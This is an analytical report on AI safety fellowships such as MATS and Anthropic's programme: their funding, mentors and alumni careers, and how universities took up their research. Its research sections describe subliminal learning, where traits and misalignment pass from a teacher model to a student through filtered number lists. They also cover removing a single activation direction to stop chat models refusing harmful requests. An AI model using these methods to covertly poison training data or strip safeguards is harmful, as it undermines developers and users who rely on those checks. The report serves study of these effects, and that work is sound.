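At MATS, lab staff volunteer as mentors and the nonprofit arranges the rest, including participants' housing and computing. MATS has claimed at different times that 75% to 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. A breakdown by type of employer, published in 2025, lists academia separately but groups frontier labs with other for-profit companies.

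### What MATS provides

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in January 2026 on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that fellows receive a grant from a third party and are not employed by MATS. Kidd thought this was part of the appeal. The interview was friendly, as the host had donated to MATS and MATS sponsors the podcast.

MATS has changed its terms with each recent cohort:

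| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical research, $8,000 for other research |

All three cohorts also get housing, meals and travel, but winter fellows will receive only about $1,600 a week, compared with the $3,850 that Anthropic offered its fellows in 2026. A low stipend may not deter many people. In summer 2023 the stipend was $4,800 a month, and 30% of the alumni who answered a later survey said they would have taken part unpaid. The increase in the compute budget is harder to explain, because Kidd said in January that most fellows spent far less than their $12,000.

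Each fellow also has a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps plan the project and keep it moving. This lets the mentor concentrate on the research, which must make volunteering easier for people with full-time jobs at a lab.

Ten or twelve weeks is often too short to finish a research project. MATS ran a four-month extension in spring 2024, and almost everyone who stayed for it felt they had only just started to build momentum. Fifty people had applied and 36 were accepted, generally with funding from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. MATS now offers a fully funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 75% of fellows continue into it. Roughly 80% of applicants to the extension are accepted, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

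As a result, most fellows now spend more than eight months in the programme, about twice as long as Anthropic's fellows. To stay that long, a doctoral student would need an extended leave of absence or a supervisor willing to accept the project as part of the thesis.

### From five participants to 120

Kidd says the first research programme had about five participants, including him. The organisers had found them through an introductory course on AI safety. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 participants and 20 mentors, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. For summer 2026, MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

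MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. If all three were as large as the summer cohort, it would train about 360 people a year, compared with 446 in total up to January 2026. Admission is still very competitive. Kidd estimated that the previous round had admitted 4% or 5% of people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. He thought the rate for the Anthropic Fellows Program was around 2%.

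The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of participants, from about one mentor for every three participants to almost one for each. Supervision per participant has probably grown less than this suggests. In winter 2023–24 a mentor typically had several participants, whereas lab staff now often mentor in groups, and some mentors in a group attend project meetings only when needed.

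### How many mentors come from the labs

MATS does not seem to publish a count of its mentors by employer. The closest thing to one is MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a description of OpenAI's stream that names 18 OpenAI staff. The list is tentative and not tied to a particular cohort. If all 18 mentored in a cohort with 100 mentors, OpenAI would supply nearly a fifth of them.

There is no similar list for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their shares are unknown. Anthropic's mentors work together in what they call a "megastream". According to MATS, the mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating a preference. In the second week each fellow gets a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor and makes the main decisions. This is close to how Anthropic runs its own fellowship, except that someone other than Anthropic pays the MATS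 fellows.

Many mentors come from outside the labs. Kidd expected David Krueger, the Montreal professor who once interned at DeepMind, to mentor in the early 2026 programme. The groups taking fellows that summer included the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several nonprofits, among them Redwood Research and LawZero. MATS profiled ten mentors for autumn 2026, none of whom works at a frontier lab. They include a group leader at Oxford, the head of the forecasting platform Metaculus and several people in biosecurity, which MATS added as a track that autumn. The labs' share of mentors probably varies a lot between tracks and is highest in experimental work on language models.

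At least four of the 18 OpenAI mentors have doctorates, from Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Princeton and Sussex. Another, Micah Carroll, is on leave from a PhD at Berkeley about AI alignment. Two others were previously in public or academic safety groups, or three if Sam Arnesen's time in a research group at New York University is counted.

 Ollie Matthews worked on the control team at UK AISI, and Gabriel Wu directed a student safety team at Harvard.

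People who worry that labs draw researchers away from academia could point out that some of these researchers might otherwise be supervising university students. Through MATS they supervise outsiders, but they help choose them, and the projects usually fit into their own research. One of the OpenAI areas on offer uses production data to build tests for monitoring a model's reasoning. Fellows working on this might see more of OpenAI's internal work than its Safety Fellows, who get no access to internal systems, but OpenAI does not explain how an outsider would get the data.

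### What alumni reported in 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only one person had chosen capabilities work.

The first two groups make up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. The true share would be 36% if none of the roughly 85 non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in a survey about it, so 78% is probably too high.

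Many were independent researchers, about three for every five people with a post. Some may have preferred to work alone, but one respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

The survey categories do not show who employed the respondents. When a reader asked about this, MATS replied that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen the first category. A doctoral student with a thesis on alignment could reasonably have chosen it too.

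The written answers give a better idea of what happened at universities. One respondent was back at Imperial College and trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research started at MATS. A third had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was planning a course on safety. A fourth was a postdoc who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. Counting university jobs would wrongly record this postdoc as a gain for safety research.

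One respondent was about to join Anthropic and would pause a PhD "for the foreseeable future", partly to gain experience of safety research on frontier models and partly to save money. Another had stayed at university but thought that taking time away for unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

MATS chose which answers to publish, so the published answers show that all these things happened but not how often. MATS reported, though, that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering work in government and policy.

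Among alumni, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, and 82% said the same of the other participants. The best mentors tended to be experienced and have time to spare, and several worked at labs. Mentors with very little time were less useful, wherever they worked.

### After the 2024 extension

The follow-up to the spring 2024 extension is the only MATS survey discussed here that counts PhD students separately. About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 participants said what they were doing. Four (22%) were doing PhDs, six were independent researchers and three had no job. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. MATS gives two figures for those at established safety organisations, 6% (one person) in its summary and about 17% (three people) further on.

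MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so. One person took a technical job at a lab, but not in safety. MATS wrote that most participants had been aiming for a frontier lab, but its survey at the end of the extension does not clearly confirm this. About 43% of the 16 respondents named an existing organisation as their first choice, and MATS does not separate labs from nonprofits in that figure.

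Many of them doubted they were ready. At least 60% worried about requirements such as the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs ask for. Others mentioned visas, which would have been a particular problem for the large group based in London. The sample may also make the labs look harder to enter than they were, since anyone who got a lab job straight after the main programme did not need an extension.

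MATS noted that moving into academia "appeared more achievable in some cases". Some of the four PhD students were probably returning to degrees they had started before MATS, since 48% of the winter 2023–24 cohort were still studying for a degree, according to Rocket and colleagues. This mildly supports the field-building view, although some of these people might have gone to a lab if one had hired them.

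The job market has changed since then. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and that FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave co-founded, was doubling. One manager on the Anthropic team had 18 people reporting to them. Teams like that need recruits who can soon manage others, so a fellow with one good paper could still struggle to be hired. A similar follow-up now might find many more people at labs than the 2024 one did, but MATS does not seem to have published one.

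### What the 80% covers

By January 2026, MATS was advertising that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. If those rates held for all 446 alumni, about 357 would work in the field and 45 would be founders. *Applying to MATS* puts the number of new organisations and research teams at more than 30. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, is one of the best known.

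Kidd said the 80% had permanent jobs in AI safety, but added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. He also thought that about 98% of alumni were employed in some way. That would leave only about nine of the 446 without work, yet three of the 18 people in the extension follow-up had been without work a year earlier. Those three may have found jobs since, or Kidd may have been counting grants as employment.

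It is also unclear whether MATS counts people in the extension as alumni working in safety. Three-quarters of a cohort now stay on for at least six months. If MATS does count them, its success rate includes people it is still supporting.

The latest figure on the MATS website is lower, with 75% of alumni from before 2026 now working in the field. The 80% came from an analysis Kidd posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, which covered only alumni from before that year. The newer figure also includes the 2025 cohorts, who have had less time to find a job. Some earlier alumni may also have left safety work, or MATS may have adopted a stricter definition. The real change could be smaller than five percentage points, since "about 80%" was a round number.

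In 2024 MATS promised to find out where each of its alumni worked. Kidd's analysis divided those in AI safety among non-profits, for-profit companies, independent research, academia and government. The for-profit share includes alumni who founded or joined start-ups, so it is not the same as the share at frontier labs. MATS also names some individual alumni, such as Joseph Bloom, whom it lists as head of model transparency at UK AISI. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst should start by December 2026 and will build a reliable record of what fellows do afterwards, so more detailed figures are unlikely before 2027.

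The type of employer matters partly because pay varies. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a lab could earn about $350,000 a year. He believed that METR, the nonprofit founded by the former CHAI intern Beth Barnes, offered more than $300,000 for most of its jobs. If he is right, some nonprofits can compete with the labs on salary for MATS alumni, which universities cannot do for PhD students.

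Kidd said that people who arrive with research experience do much better at MATS on average. He called staying in academia and getting a PhD a strong option for many people, and thought that others should perhaps found a company. His view of PhDs seems to conflict with his earlier estimate that someone starting a doctorate now might finish too late to help, unless he mainly had in mind people already partway through.

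### What one mentor's record would show

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, chooses his fellows with an unusually demanding test. Applicants spend ten hours on a small research project of their own, using any AI tools they like, and then present the results. Kidd said MATS likes this kind of test best because it is so close to the job. Rejected applicants still have a piece of research to show for their time. Nanda also runs a training period in which newcomers learn to use interpretability tools.

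Neither Nanda nor MATS seems to have published a complete list of the people he has supervised this way and where they went. A list for one mentor would be short enough for an outsider to check, and it would show whether fellows tend to follow their mentor into the same lab.

Kidd credits Evan Hubinger of Anthropic with probably doing more than any other mentor for fellows who start new lines of research. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Hubinger's fellows, now heads Apollo Research and has become a MATS mentor himself. The survey respondent who paused a PhD to join Anthropic was going to work on Hubinger's team, but did not say whether Hubinger had been their mentor. These two cases are too few to establish a pattern. MATS relies on volunteer mentors, so it could do little when Hubinger did not have time to mentor in summer 2026.

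### The Astra Fellowship

Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that recruits Anthropic's fellows and offers workspace to OpenAI's, also runs its own programme. Its fellows work in person in Berkeley for five months, with a mentor and a research manager, according to *Astra Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism website. They receive $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing.

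Astra is closer to the lab fellowships than to MATS in length and research budget. Its stipend is about half of Anthropic's and somewhat higher than MATS's, but the listing does not mention free housing. The 2026 deadline was 3 May, the same as for OpenAI's Safety Fellowship.

Constellation also helps fellows find jobs and start new organisations. This could lead them to nonprofits as easily as to labs, and Constellation has close contacts with both. It does not seem to have published figures on where Astra fellows go.

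### From one fellowship to the next

Many people take part in more than one of these programmes. For Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, mostly using what they had posted on LinkedIn. He found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The five largest programmes in his data differ a good deal:

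| Fellowship | People in the data | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

MATS participants were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it. At ERA it was the other way round, and Clay suggests that ERA may work as a feeder for other programmes. He attributes the MATS result to the programme's prestige. The MATS extension may be another reason, since participants who can stay for another six months have less need to apply elsewhere.

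MATS had its strongest links with three programmes outside the nine. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. These numbers are probably too low, because people are less likely to list a junior programme on LinkedIn once they have done a more selective one. Recent participants have also had little time to do another programme.

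Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of people did a further fellowship. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. Because some people do more than one fellowship, adding up programmes' alumni would exaggerate the number of new researchers. Someone who goes from SPAR to MATS and then to a nonprofit, for example, can be recorded as a success by both programmes.

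Clay also estimated that roughly 80% of people were still working in AI safety, most of them in the non-profit sector. He called the result directional because he had no formal definition of safety work and relied partly on AI tools. It is unclear whether he counted universities as non-profits. Several of the nine fellowships concentrate on policy or journalism, and their alumni are probably less likely to join a lab than people from MATS.

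One commenter asked Clay how many alumni work for frontier labs and in which jobs. Clay estimated about 30 people, or 4.5%, excluding those explicitly on a lab's safety team. He did not give a number for the safety teams.

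## What reached universities: papers, tools and questions

Counts of alumni jobs leave out research that other people use after its authors have moved on. University researchers have tested, extended and disputed several results from these programmes. Five of the best-known results are a Google resident's test of explanation methods, the discovery of grokking at OpenAI, two projects by Anthropic fellows, and a MATS study of how chatbots refuse requests. Because these examples are so well known, they show that universities can use work from these programmes, but not how often they use a typical participant's paper.

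### A resident's test of saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of a photo that most influenced how a neural network labeled it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. According to a footnote, the work was done in the Google AI Residency, where Julius Adebayo was in the second class.

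The simplest map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S(x) is the network's score for a label on image x. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods filter or average this map to get a cleaner picture.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until none were left. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images. If a map reflected what the original network had learned, it should have changed a lot in both tests.

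The plain gradient and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test, since their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a photo of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible long after the randomisation had begun, but the map's division of pixels into those for and against the label broke down almost at once. Someone judging by eye could easily trust a map that showed little about the network.

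Google researchers had developed integrated gradients, so through the residency the company funded work that cast some doubt on one of its own methods. This is weak evidence against the worry that companies fund only research they like, because a flaw in a technical method is much less awkward for a company than criticism of its conduct.

Other researchers soon treated the tests as a standard. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) offered a method designed to pass them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), which the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded, extended the idea to the scores researchers use to compare maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) returned to the original question with new comparisons of the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

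The tests also entered teaching. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a teaching text, describes both and explains that a map that fails can't show what the network learned, but one that passes may still be wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes another difficulty. The numerical measures sometimes showed a clear difference between two maps that looked almost the same.

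The paper came out in October 2018, the same month Google published highlights from Adebayo's class, but the highlights didn't include it. A programme's highlights can evidently be a poor guide to which work outsiders will use.

### Grokking

OpenAI's Scholars programme helped to train Alethea Power, who led the work on grokking, but it did not produce the grokking paper. OpenAI (2020) lists Power among that year's Scholars, with a final project on how the language model GPT-2 represents grammar. The grokking paper came later, when Power worked at OpenAI, and none of the other four authors was a Scholar that year. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) describes Power as the team's leader.

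In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. In the best-known run, they trained a network on half of all the possible division problems and kept the other half for testing. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but showed almost no ability to solve the test problems until about 100,000 steps. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of the test problems right.

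Researchers would normally have stopped training long before that, because a network that does well only on its training examples has usually just memorised them. According to Quanta Magazine, the team found the effect because one member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training.

Power and colleagues found that networks needed less than half as much data with weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero, as with most of the other changes they tried. When a network was trained on 25–30% of the problems in one task, removing another 1% made it take 40–50% longer to learn the rule. The networks never learned some rules. Even when given 95% of the answers for x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised them.

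The paper did not explain how a successful network got its answers, and outsiders made their biggest contribution on this question. Neel Nanda reverse-engineered a simpler network and found that it represented numbers as points on a circle, then combined them using school trigonometry rules such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

An MIT team that included Ziming Liu followed up on Nanda's result and found that some networks use a "pizza" method, based on the line halfway between two numbers on the circle, instead of this "clock" method. About 40% of the solutions were versions of one or the other, and the team could not work out the rest.

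Darshil Doshi and colleagues at the University of Maryland deliberately put errors into the training data. According to Quanta Magazine, which appears to be describing *To grok or not to grok* (2023), a network first memorised the wrong answers along with the right ones. After grokking, it gave correct answers even to the problems for which it had been shown wrong ones.

Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark also tested whether grokking occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports weaker versions with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in slightly unusual training set-ups. It attributes the delay to a mismatch between a network's error on the training data, which can stay low as its weights grow, and its error on new data, which can still be high.

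Researchers are still studying grokking. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) extends the work to physics, using a standard model of magnetism. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) audits the measurements researchers make when a network groks, and cites at least 18 other papers with grokking in the title.

Much of this research is about how networks learn and has no particular safety aim. It has still been useful for interpretability, because the right answer in modular arithmetic is always known and researchers can check in detail whether their explanation of a network is correct. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that the discovery had led to a lot of further work, but he called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything modern networks do.

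### Subliminal learning, and an argument about how general it is

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and seven colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Anthropic lists the work among its fellows' projects. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and have it write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They remove any reference to the trait from these lists and use them to train a "student" model. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls much more often than it did before the training.

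Anthropic reports that misalignment can spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering, but only when teacher and student share a base model. If so, companies that train models on the output of other models have a problem, because someone reading the training data would see nothing wrong with it.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), at the University of Zurich, confirmed the basic effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They found the original code well documented and easy to run. Each of their teacher models wrote 30,000 number lists, of which they kept 10,000 after filtering. A version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B trained on ordinary number lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while a version trained on lists from a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in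 about 78%.

Other results were less consistent. The effect was generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and it almost disappeared in another open model, Ministral 8B. With Qwen, training on lists from a teacher that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name that animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is real but far from universal.

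Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago were more sceptical. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a common training shortcut. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction, so the new weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA. B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r (the rank) limits how complicated it can be. As the researchers raised the rank, the effect first grew and then shrank. It disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

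They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. But with the right rank, the effect appeared for several animals that had shown little or none of it in the original experiments with open models.

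*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of how the trait passes from teacher to student. Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, both at Stanford, wrote it with Nanda and two others. They measured the average change in a model's internal activity when its instructions include the trait. Researchers can add this change, called a steering vector, to the model's activity to bring out the trait without any instructions. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student in nearly the same direction, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

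Blank and colleagues agreed with the original claim that the trait does not pass between different models, and thought this was because models represent concepts differently. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it can. Vishesh Anand is at the University of Cincinnati, Gonçalo Paulo is at the research group EleutherAI, and Angela Tang is independent. They used the small open models Pythia and OLMo, some of which differ in only one respect, such as their starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted how many students had a stronger preference than any student in a control group.

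| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

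These shares come from runs with many different training settings, so they don't measure how likely a company would be to see the effect in practice. But even the bottom row was well above chance. Tang and colleagues also got the effect in a Pythia model without LoRA, contrary to the Chicago result. Their main model has only 160 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the Qwen model, so both results could be right for models of different sizes.

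*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. The main experiment had only one run per setting.

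Anthropic's statement that subliminal learning only occurs with a shared base model now looks too strong; the evidence better supports saying that it occurs much more strongly with one. University researchers helped to show this in little more than a year, using mostly public models and the fellows' own code. This may partly reassure people who fear that the labs are taking independent critics away from universities, although two of the co-authors work at organisations outside universities and Nanda works at a frontier lab.

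### A tool for tracing what a model does

The other Anthropic project is the tool that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built as fellows. Anthropic names Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as their mentors. For each prompt, the tool draws a diagram called an attribution graph.

When a model completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", its internal activity consists of thousands of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. Researchers therefore train a substitute for some of the model's parts. The substitute gives roughly the same results but uses a small number of features, each of which tends to respond to something people can recognise, such as famous buildings or France.

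The attribution graph shows the active features as points. An arrow from one point to another means the first feature directly strengthened or weakened the second, and other arrows lead to the model's next word. In this example, a researcher might be able to follow a path from the words "Eiffel Tower" to a feature for Paris and then to the answer. They could test that explanation by turning the Paris feature down and checking whether the answer changes.

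*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how to calculate the strength of an arrow in the graph. An early-layer feature can affect a later one through several layers in between, and the tool adds up these contributions. However, a graph is only as good as its features, and training the substitute takes a lot of extra computing. The tool also treats the model's attention as fixed, so the graph does not explain why the model connected one word with another.

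Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues presented the tool at an academic workshop in a 2025 paper, *circuit-tracer*. The software for finding, displaying and checking such graphs had been scattered across several libraries, and they wanted to bring it together. The paper gives Hanna's affiliation as the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski's as Anthropic. The university's repository lists the paper as a publication of its Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, so it counts as output for both a university and a lab.

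Hanna has kept working on the tool. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, credits him with an update that makes it work with features trained at Meta. He also wrote a study with Ameisen, his former mentor, on whether models plan rhymes in advance.

Three later projects deal with practical problems in using the tool. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training the substitute components on a larger scale. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically, so researchers have fewer to label by hand. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares a model's graphs before and after someone edits a fact in it. In one example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome.

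*CLT-Forge* has the clearest link to universities. The Tübingen AI Center supported it with German government money, and some of its resources came through the Vector Institute in Toronto. Its other backers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so it shared some philanthropic funders with the safety programmes.

The main early partners, however, were companies and nonprofits rather than universities. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a joint project to develop the method further by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Anthropic had spent a good deal of time helping other organisations use the method properly, and academic groups without such contacts probably had to learn more of it from the published code.

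### A MATS finding about refusal

The best-known MATS example is a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, with Nanda as a mentor. They reported that in many open chat models, refusing a harmful request depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction made the models much more likely to comply, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Academic researchers have since questioned whether one direction is enough to explain refusal.

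Blank and colleagues used the same kind of intervention, adding and removing a direction, to study subliminal learning. Nanda worked on both projects, but it is unclear whether the Stanford collaboration had anything to do with MATS. The finding about refusal has clearly spread, but it is harder to say how much MATS contributed.

MATS has also helped universities through software, which a count of its papers would not include. *Circuit-Diff* runs on a version of Hanna and Piotrowski's software from Decode Research, an organisation that a MATS participant co-founded.

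### Open weights are safer than open access

Universities could take up this work because most of it needed only small or public models. Adebayo and colleagues used standard image classifiers. Power and colleagues usually used a network with only about 400,000 parameters, and experiments like theirs can run quickly on a single GPU. *Circuit-Diff* works with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. People can view its saved graphs without a GPU but need one to make new graphs.

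Subliminal learning was partly an exception. The main experiments used a service that let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. That service is no longer available, so van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat those experiments. OpenAI also did not disclose how its fine-tuning worked, which gave Nief and colleagues another reason to avoid its models.

Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI commonly use both public interfaces and open-weight models. A company can withdraw a public interface at any time, but a university can keep an open model it has downloaded. Using open weights where possible therefore makes it more likely that academics can still check a fellow's result in five years.

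Judging the programmes by work that universities can repeat has a drawback, because research that needs a lab's own systems is much less likely to reach universities in a form they can test. None of these five projects depended on access to a lab's unreleased models, so the labs' most important contributions were probably time, money and supervision.

### Courses, theses and new groups

Courses, doctoral theses and new research groups would be stronger evidence than citations that a programme had changed what universities do, because a university researcher can cite a fellow's paper once and then return to other work. However, there is less evidence of this kind.

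Teaching materials include *Trustworthy Machine Learning* and OpenAI's *Spinning Up* tutorial, but it is unclear how many students have learned from either.

A few people have spent years on questions that began in these projects. Adebayo listed an MIT address on the 2018 paper, and two years later he published a study of explanations as a tool for debugging models. His co-authors on that study included Michael Muelly and Been Kim, who had also worked on the earlier paper. At MIT, Liu worked on at least three studies of grokking. This is about what one would expect from a doctoral student with a continuing research project, and some of the work may well have gone into theses.

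Academic workshops are another small sign of continuity. Hanna and colleagues presented their software in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work. The Zurich researchers seem to have written their subliminal learning study for the following year's workshop, judging by the name of their code repository. At BlackboxNLP, researchers with no connection to Anthropic can discuss both fellows' projects.

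None of the five projects seems to have led a university to set up a new research group. Most of the academic follow-up came from people already at universities, and some came from outside them, such as Tang and Anand's work in EleutherAI's summer research programme.

Academics have had years to build lasting work on grokking and the saliency tests, but the Anthropic fellows' projects are too recent to judge in the same way. A student who read about subliminal learning in 2025 and chose a PhD because of it would probably not finish until about 2030.

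## Who chooses the questions, and whether alumni stay in safety work

Lab researchers usually propose the projects they supervise, and newcomers choose among them and help shape them. Most alumni whose later work is known have stayed in safety research. Estimates of the share who moved into capabilities work range from about 1% to about 10%, mainly because they cover different groups of people and use different definitions of safety and capabilities work.

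### How a project gets chosen

An Anthropic fellow picks from projects that the company's researchers pitch, all in line with its research priorities. In Anthropic's stream at MATS, fellows can also pitch their own ideas, according to MATS. But the main mentor makes the key decisions, so a fellow with an original idea still needs a mentor willing to supervise it. *Applying to MATS* says that most fellows elsewhere at MATS work out the project with their mentor in the first few weeks.

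Some mentors come from outside the company. Anthropic lists Owain Evans, who runs the nonprofit Truthful AI, among the mentors for the project on subliminal learning, one of the fellows' most widely tested results.

Mentors also decide who gets in. Ryan Kidd has called mentors, rather than fellows, the "main client" of MATS. They work unpaid, and MATS cannot make them take someone they don't want. In a forum discussion, a MATS representative acknowledged that more and more mentors care mainly about applicants' ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. The representative saw this as an advantage, but it may also mean that fewer fellows arrive with reasons to question the project they are offered.

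*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis that seems to come from inside the programme, describes the central screening stage that MATS added for summer 2026. Language models did the first screening of about 2,200 applicants and scored those who passed. The top 600 or so could then apply to particular streams, which ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

Research skills made up half of the score for experimental work. MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience closely matched the streams they were interested in, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring subject, and by 0.6 if it was further away. If the scale ran to 100, a research score of 80 would add 40 points to the total for an applicant with closely related experience, but only 24 for one with distant experience. So before any mentor had read an application, the formula favoured people who already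 worked on the mentors' subjects.

### Who chooses the mentors

More researchers want to mentor at MATS than it can support. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 participants, but MATS expected to have about 80. Whoever chooses the mentors therefore has a lot of influence over which research gets done.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that this depends mainly on ratings from a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations. MATS also makes some "diversity picks", because it thinks the committee as a whole could be biased. MATS told a reader that it has kept the committee members' names private so that they can rate colleagues honestly, as in anonymous peer review. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from seeing how many members work at labs.

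The committee has tended to give governance researchers low ratings, although many of its members are governance researchers themselves. In January 2026, governance made up about 10% of the MATS portfolio, compared with 27% for model evaluations and 26% for interpretability. Kidd thinks good governance research is harder to do, partly because it is less obvious what anyone could act on, and he noted that other fellowships specialise in it. The small share is therefore weak evidence that labs are keeping awkward subjects out.

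MATS does little advocacy. Kidd said that MATS, as a charity, has to keep such work to a minimum, has spent nothing on it, and wants to stay politically neutral. But he expected David Krueger, the Montreal professor and critic of the AI companies, to supervise research on public messaging about AI. MATS evidently has some room for critics, at least those who work at universities.

### How this differs from a PhD

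Doctoral students can't freely choose their subject either. A professor with a grant to study robots can rarely pay a student to study something else, and most professors prefer students who share their interests. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they had gained, one of the four most common answers was "advancing my particular projects", and many professors would probably say the same about their students.

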